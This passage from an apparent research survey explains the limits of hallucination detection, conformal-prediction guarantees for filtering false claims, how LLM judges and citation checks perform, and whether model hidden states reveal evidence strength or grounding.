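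True examples can rule out a candidate world that lacks a true statement, but never one that contains every true statement and some false ones too. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the actual world, K, from true examples alone. Getting a detector from a learner is easy, because anyone who has identified K can compare the model's output, G, with it statement by statement. To get a learner from a detector, they run the detector on each candidate world as if it were a model's output. The true examples eliminate candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector eliminates those that contain a false one. The first candidate on the list to survive both tests is K.

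In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out when such identification is possible. Each world needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it also contains. The world where everything is true has no tell-tale in the numbered example, because any finite set of statements also fits into a smaller world. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes that identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Some collections do pass. If world i consists of the multiples of i, the smallest number read out so far will eventually be i. (Karbasi and colleagues list this collection as an impossible one, but it meets the condition they state.)

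Detection becomes possible when errors are labelled. The adversary now reads out every possible statement, each labelled true or false. The detector guesses "doesn't hallucinate" until a statement labelled false appears that is in the model's output set, and guesses "hallucinates" from then on. If the model does hallucinate, one of its false statements will eventually be read out, so this rule works for every countable collection of worlds.

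The second theorem depends on a strong assumption: the adversary eventually labels every statement, so the detector is comparing the model with a complete answer key. Even then, a guess of "doesn't hallucinate" could still turn out to be wrong at any point, though a guess of "hallucinates" is final. Both theorems concern whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular answer is a hallucination. In practice, they imply that a detector generally needs examples of falsehoods as well as truths, and researchers already train most probes on both. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs.

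### Setting a threshold from checked answers

A more modest guarantee, which allows some errors, needs surprisingly few labels. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, obtained one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to limit future ones. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a model's answers to a sample of questions and split each answer into separate claims.
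2. Give every claim a score that is meant to be higher for claims more likely to be true.
3. Have someone label each claim true or false, and find the lowest safe cut-off for each answer, above which only true claims remain.
4. Choose a single threshold from these cut-offs.
5. Split and score each new answer in the same way, drop the claims that score below the threshold, and merge the rest into a shorter answer.

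Suppose an answer about Abraham Lincoln makes four claims. "He was the 16th president" scores 0.95, "he led the Union in the Civil War" 0.90, "he was born in Idaho" 0.60 and "he was a lawyer" 0.50. Only the claim about Idaho is false, so the lowest safe cut-off is just above 0.60. That cut-off also removes the true claim that Lincoln was a lawyer.

Each checked answer contributes one such cut-off, however many claims it contains. If there are n checked answers and α is the share of new answers allowed to contain a false claim, the threshold is the kth smallest cut-off, where

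k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 checked answers and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 cut-offs.

The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the checked ones, this cut-off is equally likely to hold any place when all 100 cut-offs are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the threshold is high enough to remove every false claim. In general, the chance of removing every false claim is at least 1 − α. For this kind of filter, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two cut-offs are equal.

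By the same formula, stricter guarantees require more checked answers, at least nine for an allowance of 10% and at least 99 for an allowance of 1%. With an allowance of zero, k is n + 1, which is more than the number of cut-offs available, so the only safe choice is to drop every claim. The method therefore can't produce a useful certificate in the strict sense, no matter how many answers someone has checked.

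### The labels provide the guarantee

The proof doesn't depend on what the scores measure. Mohri and Hashimoto tried scoring claims at random, by position in the answer, by GPT-4's stated confidence, and by how many of five further samples repeated the claim, and the guarantee holds for all four. It would also hold for a probe or for entropy, even on citations, where entropy ranks real and invented references in the wrong order. A bad score removes more true claims, because the threshold has to rise further to remove the false ones.

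Stated confidence and agreement between samples are internal signals that can't guarantee correctness alone, but this method uses them to provide a guarantee. Agreement between samples gave the best results. The researchers labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 requests for a short biography, and only about a quarter were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On 50 questions that people had typed into Google, dropping about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

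The filtered answers can be bare. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a political activist from Bessarabia, that covered his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. The filter kept only his dates of birth and death, his nationality, his region and the fact that he was a political activist.

Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that a language model adds nothing false when it merges the surviving claims into readable text. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) point out that the model can introduce new false claims at this step. They instead use the checked answers to set a minimum score for a whole answer, then sample from the model's answers that reach it, and abstain as a fallback. On biographies and maths problems, this gave more useful answers than filtering did at the same target.

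### An average over many answers

The 90% applies to answers as a group and doesn't mean any particular answer has a 90% chance of being correct. As with a perfectly calibrated signal, nothing identifies the roughly 10% of filtered answers that still contain a false claim.

The guarantee is also an average over which answers happened to be checked. An unlucky sample of easy questions gives a threshold that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The average result closely matched the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each test used only 25 answers. When a threshold is set using 99 checked answers, its true success rate has a standard deviation of about three points.

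An answer with no claims left counts as correct, which inflates the success rate. Suppose 90% of filtered answers contain no false claims, but 40% are empty. Then only 50 out of every 60 non-empty answers, or 83%, are free of false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the success rate among them. They found that filters set to high targets often left too little of an answer to be useful, even when the model had been given a document containing the information it needed.

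### When one topic is harder than the rest

An average can hide large differences between topics. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard. A threshold that succeeds on 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones succeeds on 90% overall, but someone who asks only hard questions gets a false claim in 55% of the answers.

The ideal guarantee, one that holds for each question separately, is impossible without further assumptions, as Ye, Pan and Li (2026) note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. The checked answers may include no other answer to the same question, so any estimate of the error rate on that question has to rely on answers to questions that someone considers similar. This is the generality problem again, because the data alone don't determine which questions count as similar.

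Ye and colleagues choose some measurable features of the questions, such as difficulty, and let the threshold vary with them. Their guarantee then holds on average for groups of questions defined by those features. A second version aims above the target to allow for an unlucky sample of checked answers. The extra margin shrinks with the square root of the number of checked answers, so halving it takes about four times as many. Both versions guarantee that the answers returned for a question include at least one correct one, which is weaker than guaranteeing that every claim is true.

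A simpler approach is to set a separate threshold for each group. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, do this for whole answers, using scores that combine the judgements of three large open models. They rank an answer's claims from most to least likely to be true and multiply the scores together until the product falls below a threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three claims. (Their full rule sometimes keeps one more claim at random, to avoid being stricter than necessary.)

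They compared this with Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold on answers to medical questions, which they divided by how likely the answers were to contain false claims. The target was for 80% of filtered answers to have no false claims:

| Medical answers | Single threshold | Threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk: free of false claims | 84% | 79% |
| Medium risk: free of false claims | 83% | 79% |
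| High risk: free of false claims | 73% | 80% |
| All answers: share of claims kept | 6% | 71% |

The separate thresholds came within a percentage point of the target in every group. The comparison of how much each method kept is less reliable, because the single-threshold method's performance evidently depends heavily on the scores and answers used. On biographies, Noh and colleagues' version of that method kept 2% of claims at this target, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's original had kept around half.

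The new method, too, kept fewer claims at stricter targets. In medical answers, it kept 50% of claims at a target of 90% and 30% at 95%. Setting a separate threshold for each topic also requires more labels. If 99 checked answers are split equally among 11 topics, each topic has nine. With a 10% allowance, each topic's threshold is then the strictest of its nine cut-offs. With only eight answers per topic, the filter would have to drop everything.

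Reasoning is harder to filter because later steps depend on earlier ones. In a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, "p² is even" makes sense only if "p² = 2q²" has been kept. One existing method therefore keeps a step only if every step it relies on is also kept. According to Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, this method removes up to 60% of true claims when the error allowance is below 10%, because it scores claims with a hand-made formula. They instead trained a scoring rule to keep as many true claims as possible. This increased the number kept by up to 141% on competition maths problems without weakening the guarantee.

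### When the questions or the facts change

All of these guarantees assume that the checked and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) deliberately broke this assumption. It used arithmetic problems to set a rule for how much of a model's worked solution to keep, with an error allowance of 5%. On school maths word problems, the rule let errors through 14.8% of the time. Probes also often fail on new datasets, but here the guarantee itself no longer held.

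Changing the model can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues used Mohri and Hashimoto's labels for GPT-4's answers to set thresholds for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of answers free of false claims fell below the target, most clearly on competition maths. It also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough such falsehoods to the checked answers brought the share back to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. This fix also requires guessing how common the falsehoods will be, and the share still fell short when the researchers set the proportion too low.

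If the new questions differ visibly from the old ones, the difference can be partly corrected for. Noh and colleagues set their thresholds on easier medical questions and tested them on harder ones. They aimed for 80% of answers to be free of false claims, but only 65% to 77% were, depending on which of three risk groups the answers fell in. They then resampled the checked answers to resemble the new ones in length and in how consistently a model repeated its claims. This raised the range to 75% to 84%, though two of the three groups were still below the target.

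Resampling can't correct for a change in the facts. Suppose a company checks 99 answers about officeholders in a quiet month, and then several countries hold elections. More of the answers will be wrong, but the scores will stay the same, as with President Marsh's death. The company then has to check a new sample of answers.

### A gauge that checks itself

Having the model label its own answers, which is faster than checking them from outside, runs into what philosophers call the bootstrapping problem. In an example Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, a driver called Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. But she has never checked the tank, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have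 had the same record.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism. If the gauge is reliable, a reliabilist has to accept that each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified, and it is then hard to say which later step goes wrong. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. But if people must establish a source's reliability before they trust it, it is hard to see how they could begin, since they would need another source to establish that reliability.

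Philosophers disagree about how to resolve this, but hardly anyone thinks Roxanne has tested her gauge. A language model that labels its own answers from memory is in the same position. If it gets 70% of trivia questions right but marks every answer that matches its memory as correct, its measured accuracy will be 100%. The conformal formula can be applied to these labels, but the resulting 90% guarantee would cover only agreement with the model's own labels.

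Agreement between samples can help predict correctness, but researchers learned this by comparing the answers with labels from outside the model. If two models learned the same wrong date from the same chronicles, their agreement adds no evidence that the date is right.

Published experiments sometimes come close to relying on a model to check its own answers. Mason and Anand used the small model Qwen3 4B to help grade a set of responses that included its own. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to label claims as true or false, to write the reference material for the maths problems and, in some experiments, to generate the answers as well. Both groups compared the automatic labels with human ones, which provided a check from outside the models.

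### Where the labels come from

Human labellers need evidence too. Mohri and Hashimoto define a correct answer as one that a reference entails, and suggest that the reference could be Wikipedia or everything a Google search can find. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid crowdworkers. They checked the claims using Google, then counted factual and subjective claims as correct and unverifiable and false ones as incorrect.

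This scheme counts a true claim as an error if no website mentions it, and a false claim as correct if every website repeats it. A label of "true" therefore means only that the checker's evidence supported the claim. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a function to test whether a reference supports each claim, and explicitly treats the result as the truth. The 90% guarantee is that a checker with the same evidence and the same way of judging it would find no errors in 90% of the filtered answers.

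How far this guarantee falls short of truth depends on the checker. Suppose that 2% of filtered answers pass the check even though they contain a false claim. If the check passes at least 90% of the filtered answers, then at least 88% are free of false claims. Estimating the 2% requires checking again with better evidence, such as original documents instead of web pages, or a temperature measured on Everest instead of one printed in a brochure. Each round can bring the labels closer to the truth, but the checkers eventually have to trust a source they haven't tested.

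Grading can also introduce errors when the facts are not in doubt. Mason and Anand knew in advance which of their questions had no answer, but still had to grade the responses. Their first grading program looked for the expected answer or for standard phrases of refusal, and it was only 68.8% accurate. For example, when a model correctly replied that something was "not a real syndrome", the program didn't count this as a refusal. It also missed fabrications that came with a few words of caution.

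The second version used simple programs for questions with clear answers and a language model for the rest. On 80 randomly chosen responses, it agreed with a human 75 times, or 93.8%. The human was one of the two researchers, which they disclose. The second version was too lenient in two of the five disagreements and too strict in the other three, so there is no sign of a strong bias. With only 80 responses, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%.

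A grader this accurate is good enough to show that entropy is informative, but less adequate for strict guarantees. It wrongly accepted 2.5% of responses in that sample. At that rate, a filter with a 1% error allowance could let through more false answers because of bad labels than because of its threshold.

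## How support can be certified, and whether internal signals reveal it

Guaranteeing that evidence supports an answer doesn't require finding out whether the answer is true. One can fix the evidence in advance and check each answer against it. The last part of Karpowicz's Theorem 11 separates support from truth. The theorem also sets out what such a check depends on, when a program can carry it out, and what information the program needs.

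### Three facts and one rule

Suppose the evidence E contains three facts:

- Ana is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Carla.
- Carla is a parent of Dev.

The only permitted step is that if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. Applying this rule once adds "Ana is a grandparent of Carla" and "Ben is a grandparent of Dev". Applying it again adds nothing, because it uses only claims about parents. The closure E* therefore has five claims.

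Both claims in the answer "Ana is Carla's grandparent, and Carla is Dev's parent" are in the closure, so the evidence supports the answer. The answer "Ana is Carla's grandparent and Dev's great-grandparent" is unsupported, because its second claim is outside the closure. That claim follows from the facts and the meaning of "great-grandparent", but the checker can't pass it until someone adds a rule for great-grandparents.

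By part (i) of the theorem, whether an answer is supported depends only on its claims, K(r), and the closure, E*. This follows because the test K(r) ⊆ E* compares only these two sets, and building the closure takes only the evidence and the permitted steps, neither of which involves the true answer to the question. If Ana turns out not to be Ben's parent, the first answer is false but still supported.

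A verdict can exist even if no program can compute it. Part (ii) gives two conditions under which a program can. The answer must make a finite number of claims, and membership in the closure must be decidable, meaning some program always stops with a correct yes or no for any claim. The checker runs that program on each claim and passes the answer if every result is yes. An answer with five claims needs at most five runs, and each run stops, so the check always ends.

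Real answers meet the first condition, but the second can fail. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. First-order logic is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A program can still list everything that follows from the premises, so it will eventually reach any supported claim, but it may search forever for an unsupported one.

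A certificate needs less than part (ii) provides, because it may reject supported answers. For example, a checker that spends an hour searching for a derivation, and rejects any claim it hasn't derived by then, will never pass an unsupported claim.

### What the checker has to know

Part (iii) concerns a single checker that must give the right verdict on every possible answer. The checker passes a one-claim answer exactly when the claim is in the closure, so its verdicts on these answers determine the whole closure. The information it uses must therefore be enough to determine the closure too. For example, with four people and the relations of parent, grandparent and great-grandparent, there are 36 possible claims about two different people. The checker passes five of these claims and rejects the other 31, and the five it passes make up E*.

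That information can come partly from inside the model. Karpowicz counts both what the checker observes of the model and what it receives from elsewhere. The model's activations might carry what the checker needs if the documents were in the prompt, but if the model never received them, someone has to give them to the checker.

The requirement is also weaker for a checker that handles a narrower range of answers. If no answer mentions Dev, for example, the checker needs no claims about Dev.

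Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured what happens when judges, language models that check another system's output, lack the evidence. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages didn't say. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

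On a larger collection of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good ones it leaves alone.) The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it was still less accurate than the cheapest judge with it. When a judge checked one answer using only the most relevant 11% of the source, it kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source.

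### Splitting an answer into claims

Claims about Ana's family are easy to check because they all have a fixed form. Ordinary sentences don't, and nobody has written down a complete list of permitted steps for reasoning in English, so practical systems approximate both halves of the test. A language model splits the answer into claims, which approximate K(r). A trained judge then estimates whether the evidence entails each claim, instead of looking it up in E*.

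Splitting an answer into claims rarely adds anything false, but it does leave things out. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. A model split the summaries into claims, and two people checked the results for 100 summaries. None of the 1,379 claims misrepresented a summary, and only 24 had other faults, such as a pronoun with no clear reference. But the model left out 273 facts, about one in six. The judge can't check a claim that was left out, so an unsupported fact can go undetected however good the judge is. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) likewise found 409 of 410 extracted claims faithful to the original answers, though 13 of the claims made sense only with the surrounding text.

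The other difficulty is that very fine splitting can remove context that a claim depends on, as *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes. For example, "the drug is safe for adults under 60" might become "the drug is safe", which the evidence may not support. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when splitting was too coarse, a statement with several parts sometimes passed as a single unit even though the evidence supported only some of them.

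### How often the judges are wrong

Judges do fairly well on tidy tests, but even those tests contain wrong labels and ambiguous examples. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 collections of claims paired with documents, after discarding about 42% of the original examples because the claims were impossible to verify as written. Of the remaining examples, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a football article mentioned the "Red Devils" and the claim mentioned "United". Whether a reader accepts the claim may depend on knowing that both names refer to Manchester United.

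Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the models the researchers compared without worked examples, and its score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100 after they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases. The score is macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and averages over the two verdicts. Part of the judge's apparent error therefore came from the answer key. The ambiguous cases are a deeper problem because the verdict depends on how much common knowledge to allow, which a better judge can't settle.

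Other tests found errors in both directions:

- *GroundedGEO* (2026) compared three judges with human verdicts on 370 claims. The judges tended to be credulous. The best caught 82% of the claims it should have penalised and the worst only 27%.
- *NewsBench* (2026) found that a judge of news claims rejected too many that experts had accepted. When a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections, however, 60% were either correct or at least debatable.
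- *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that leading models checking legal citations mistook a page on the right topic for one that supported the point.
- *Averaging Bias* (2026) had a person check 492 sentences from summaries. The best judge disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst on as many as 29%.

Judges can agree about a system's overall support rate while disagreeing about individual claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two judges assessed the same 9,226 cited claims. One found 51% supported and the other 52%, but they gave different verdicts on a quarter of the claims. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates average at least 12.5%. Such judges are useful for comparing systems, but not for certifying a particular claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic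 Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote doesn't solve this, because there is no reference for correcting the vote unless people label some of the answers.

A result from Kumar and colleagues suggests that judges aren't testing whether a claim belongs to a closure. On news summaries, giving a judge the original article made its flags more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. Under Karpowicz's definition, extra evidence can only enlarge the closure, so it can't make a supported claim unsupported. The judge may have started flagging harmless differences from the reference.

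### How often citations support the text

The best recent figures for citations are estimates, because they come from studies that used judges of this kind. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from Google's summaries in March and April 2026 and found that 89.0% agreed with the pages the summaries cited. The pages didn't mention another 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. People who rechecked 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 98.

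Health questions gave a much worse result. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026. A classifier found that cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (plausible range 45% to 69%). Another fifth of all statements in Google's summaries were factual claims with no citation. The gap between the two studies probably comes from both the harder questions and the different judges.

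Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have a similar problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the limit on searching rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these support rates may be too low, because the method applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

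Partial support is common too. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that agents made to real papers and trials when answering biomedical research questions. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong source in the remaining 15.9%. A strict test of K(r) ⊆ E* would reject the partly supported claims as well as those citing the wrong source.

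Agnoli and colleagues also compared support with accuracy, using criteria that physicians had written for each question, and found a correlation of 0.01. Summaries without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. The researchers suggest that Google's model may answer largely from its weights and find citations afterwards, though they can't confirm this from their data. Classifier errors would also hide a weak relationship, and on shorter questions the correlation was 0.06. Either way, a reader could learn very little about the summaries' medical accuracy from how well their citations matched the text.

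### Choosing the evidence

Even with a perfect judge, someone must decide what belongs in E and what to do when its contents disagree. Xu and colleagues give the example of a summary that called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director. One cited page dated the film to 2023 and another to 2024, and the researchers counted such claims as inconsistent with the sources. Karpowicz's closure would contain both dates, so the same claim would pass. Both verdicts are correct under their own rules for handling conflicts.

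Support can also go out of date. Many medical practices were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. A check made before the trial could correctly report that the evidence favoured the practice. That report would still be correct about the earlier evidence, but it would be a bad guide to treatment now. Adding the trial to E isn't enough, because a closure that never drops a conclusion also keeps the old recommendation. Someone has to remove the old guideline or rank the trial above it. A certificate of support should therefore name the evidence it used and give its date.

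The same thing can happen within a single document. *The Warrant Gap* separates out cases where a passage supports a claim on its own but context from elsewhere defeats that support. Giving a judge only the most relevant passage usually takes less compute, but the judge may then miss the paragraph that retracts the claim.

Karpowicz leaves the choice of evidence to whoever operates the system. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to make that choice explicit with a table that scores six types of source from 1 to 5 for suitability in each of ten subject areas. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. A panel of ten specialists per subject checked the scores.

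The researchers applied this table, along with a separate test of support, to 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. Of these citations, 27.1% were to unsuitable sources and 30.6% misrepresented what the source said. Models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time, while for Claude Haiku the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A checker that tested only support would rate Claude Haiku far above GPT-5 and would not detect unsuitable sources such as blogs.

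In most search products, the search engine and the model choose the evidence, rather than an independent person, and they often do so separately for each question. Karpowicz requires that the choice not depend on the true answer, but that requirement doesn't stop a system from picking pages that agree with the answer it was already going to give. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that search and research tools often gave one-sided answers to debated questions. Every sentence of such an answer could pass a support check against the pages the tool had selected.

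### Machine-checked proofs

In practice, mathematics comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. The evidence is a list of axioms, the permitted steps are rules of inference, and both are written in an unambiguous formal language. Deciding whether an arbitrary statement follows from the axioms may still be impossible, but a proof checker such as Lean doesn't have to do that. Whoever claims that a statement follows has to supply the derivation, and the program only checks that each step obeys the rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how confident the author was.

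A proof that passes a proof checker shows that the statement follows from the axioms. For anyone who accepts the axioms, this support establishes that the statement is true. The checker could still have a bug, which is why its designers keep the part that everything else depends on small. A more common problem is that the formal statement differs from what people think it says. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero by definition, so "2 − 3 = 0" has a valid proof. A reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will come away with a false belief.

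The exact statement would matter just as much for an important result. Suppose an AI system finds a proof that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes, and Lean accepts it. A journalist might report that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the proof would cover only even numbers beyond some point, and the theorem might not specify that point.

Few answers outside mathematics and software can be treated this way. To translate a medical guideline into axioms, someone would first have to settle every ambiguity in it, and the translation could introduce new mistakes.

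### Whether models register the strength of evidence

The argument from two possible worlds doesn't rule out an internal signal that certifies support when all the evidence is in the prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether existing signals track support at all. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested a looser kind of support, the strength of the medical evidence behind a claim. The prompt did not include that evidence, so any signal had to come from the claim's wording or from what the model had learned in training.

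The study used 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 20,611 clinical claims, each with one of four grades of evidence from "high" to "very low". For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a linear probe to read the grade from the hidden state of the claim's last token. He also asked the models to state the grade. Sixteen gave usable answers, which were right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

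The probes were right 47% of the time. This sounds much better, but 48.5% of the test claims had the grade "low", so a rule that always answered "low" would have beaten them. The AUROCs are more informative. These are medians across the models, except that the third row is a single classifier, which uses no language model:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.72 |
| Probe trained on shuffled grades | 0.45 |
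| Classifier that sees only the words of the claim | 0.79 |
| Probe tested on new medical topics | 0.58 |
| Probe tested on a grading system absent from its training | 0.52 |

The probes clearly detected a signal that the models' stated grades didn't convey. But counting words and word fragments worked better than reading hidden states, and combining the two methods worked worse than counting alone. The signal also nearly vanished on claims from a different grading system, which shouldn't happen if it measured evidence strength in general. The smallest model gave the best result. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the signal largely reflects the claim's vocabulary.

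About 96% of the graded claims came from one automatic database of trial reports, and their grades rank individual trials by estimated risk of bias. A probe could predict these grades from the style of the reports without detecting how many other studies agree with each trial.

### Separating strength from truth

The study also tested whether the probes were detecting truth or evidence strength. The two were hard to tell apart in the full collection, where the direction for evidence strength predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.84. One reason is that the collection includes 395 medical practices that had seemed well supported before a trial overturned them. Most of these claims have a high evidence grade and are false, so a probe could link high grades with falsehood.

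Tayebi Arasteh therefore built a balanced set in which grade and truth were unrelated, with 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims at low grades and 117 of each at high grades. The directions for strength and truth were at right angles. On this set, the strength direction predicted truth no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and the truth direction carried almost no information about the grade.

This design rules out the possibility that the strength signal is just a truth signal, but it is weaker evidence that models represent strength separately. Nearly all the low-grade claims in the balanced set came from one database of trial results and were graded by a rule of thumb, while the high-grade claims came from other sources. A probe separated the grades almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but it could have done so by detecting the source. The experiment may therefore have shown only that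 models represent writing style and truth along different directions.

### Detecting whether an answer used its documents

A more direct approach is to look at how a model processes the documents in its prompt. ReDeEP, which did poorly when Dubanowska and colleagues scored it on each task separately, estimates how much an answer draws on the prompt and how much on parametric memory. *FACTUM* (2026) criticises ReDeEP's measure of context for covering the entire prompt, because instructions and the user's question dilute the signal from the documents. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate the two kinds of score across a small model's layers and attention heads, then train a classifier on them. They found that unsupported answers tend to occur when feed-forward steps in the later layers add too much from memory.

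The "Canberra" answer with a citation added afterwards and the summary about Sadiq Khan illustrate that relying on a document differs from being supported by it. Even a perfect detector of reliance would therefore make mistakes as a test of support. It would still be valuable for finding out where an answer came from, which comparing the answer with its source can't reveal.

Tan and colleagues' classifier, trained on signals from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, also worked on answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. The small model only reads those answers, so its activations can't show what GPT-4.1-mini relied on. The classifier must be responding to how the answer's text fits the documents.

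*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a second model, the observer, to read the documents, the question and the finished answer without generating anything. A linear probe takes the average of the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and estimates the probability that part of the answer is unsupported. Because the observer needs only the text, the method works on answers from closed commercial models.

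The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others. Across four observers, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894. When the researchers asked the same observers whether anything in the answer was unsupported, the AUROC was 0.418 to 0.728. The observers' hidden states evidently contain information about support that their replies don't convey. Averaging one probe's score with the score from a separate detector of unsupported passages raised the AUROC to 0.924.

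A rule that only recognised the task had scored 0.71 on RAGTruth, so the results for each task matter more than the overall figure. Within each task, the probes still had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 on business descriptions, 0.86 to 0.87 on question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. ReDeEP had scored only 0.40 to 0.64. This is the best evidence so far that hidden states reveal support. Leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. However, answers from a new model are an easier test than new kinds of document, on which Dubanowska and colleagues saw other detectors fall to chance.

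None of these signals certifies support. The best single probe still ranks about one pair in ten in the wrong order, and its threshold has to be chosen carefully. On answers from the two models that made the fewest errors, where only about 10% contained unsupported material, the probe's F1 score at the default threshold fell to about 0.40. The probe was also trained on human labels, so it can't settle cases like "United" and the "Red Devils", where the labellers would disagree.

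Everything needed to judge support can be in the observer's prompt, whereas no activation can reveal that President Marsh died an hour ago. Probes for support could therefore keep improving, and we can already use checked answers to limit how often unsupported claims get through, just as we can for false claims. A guarantee without exceptions requires someone to write the evidence, the claims and the permitted steps in a form that a program can check, which makes the internal signal unnecessary.
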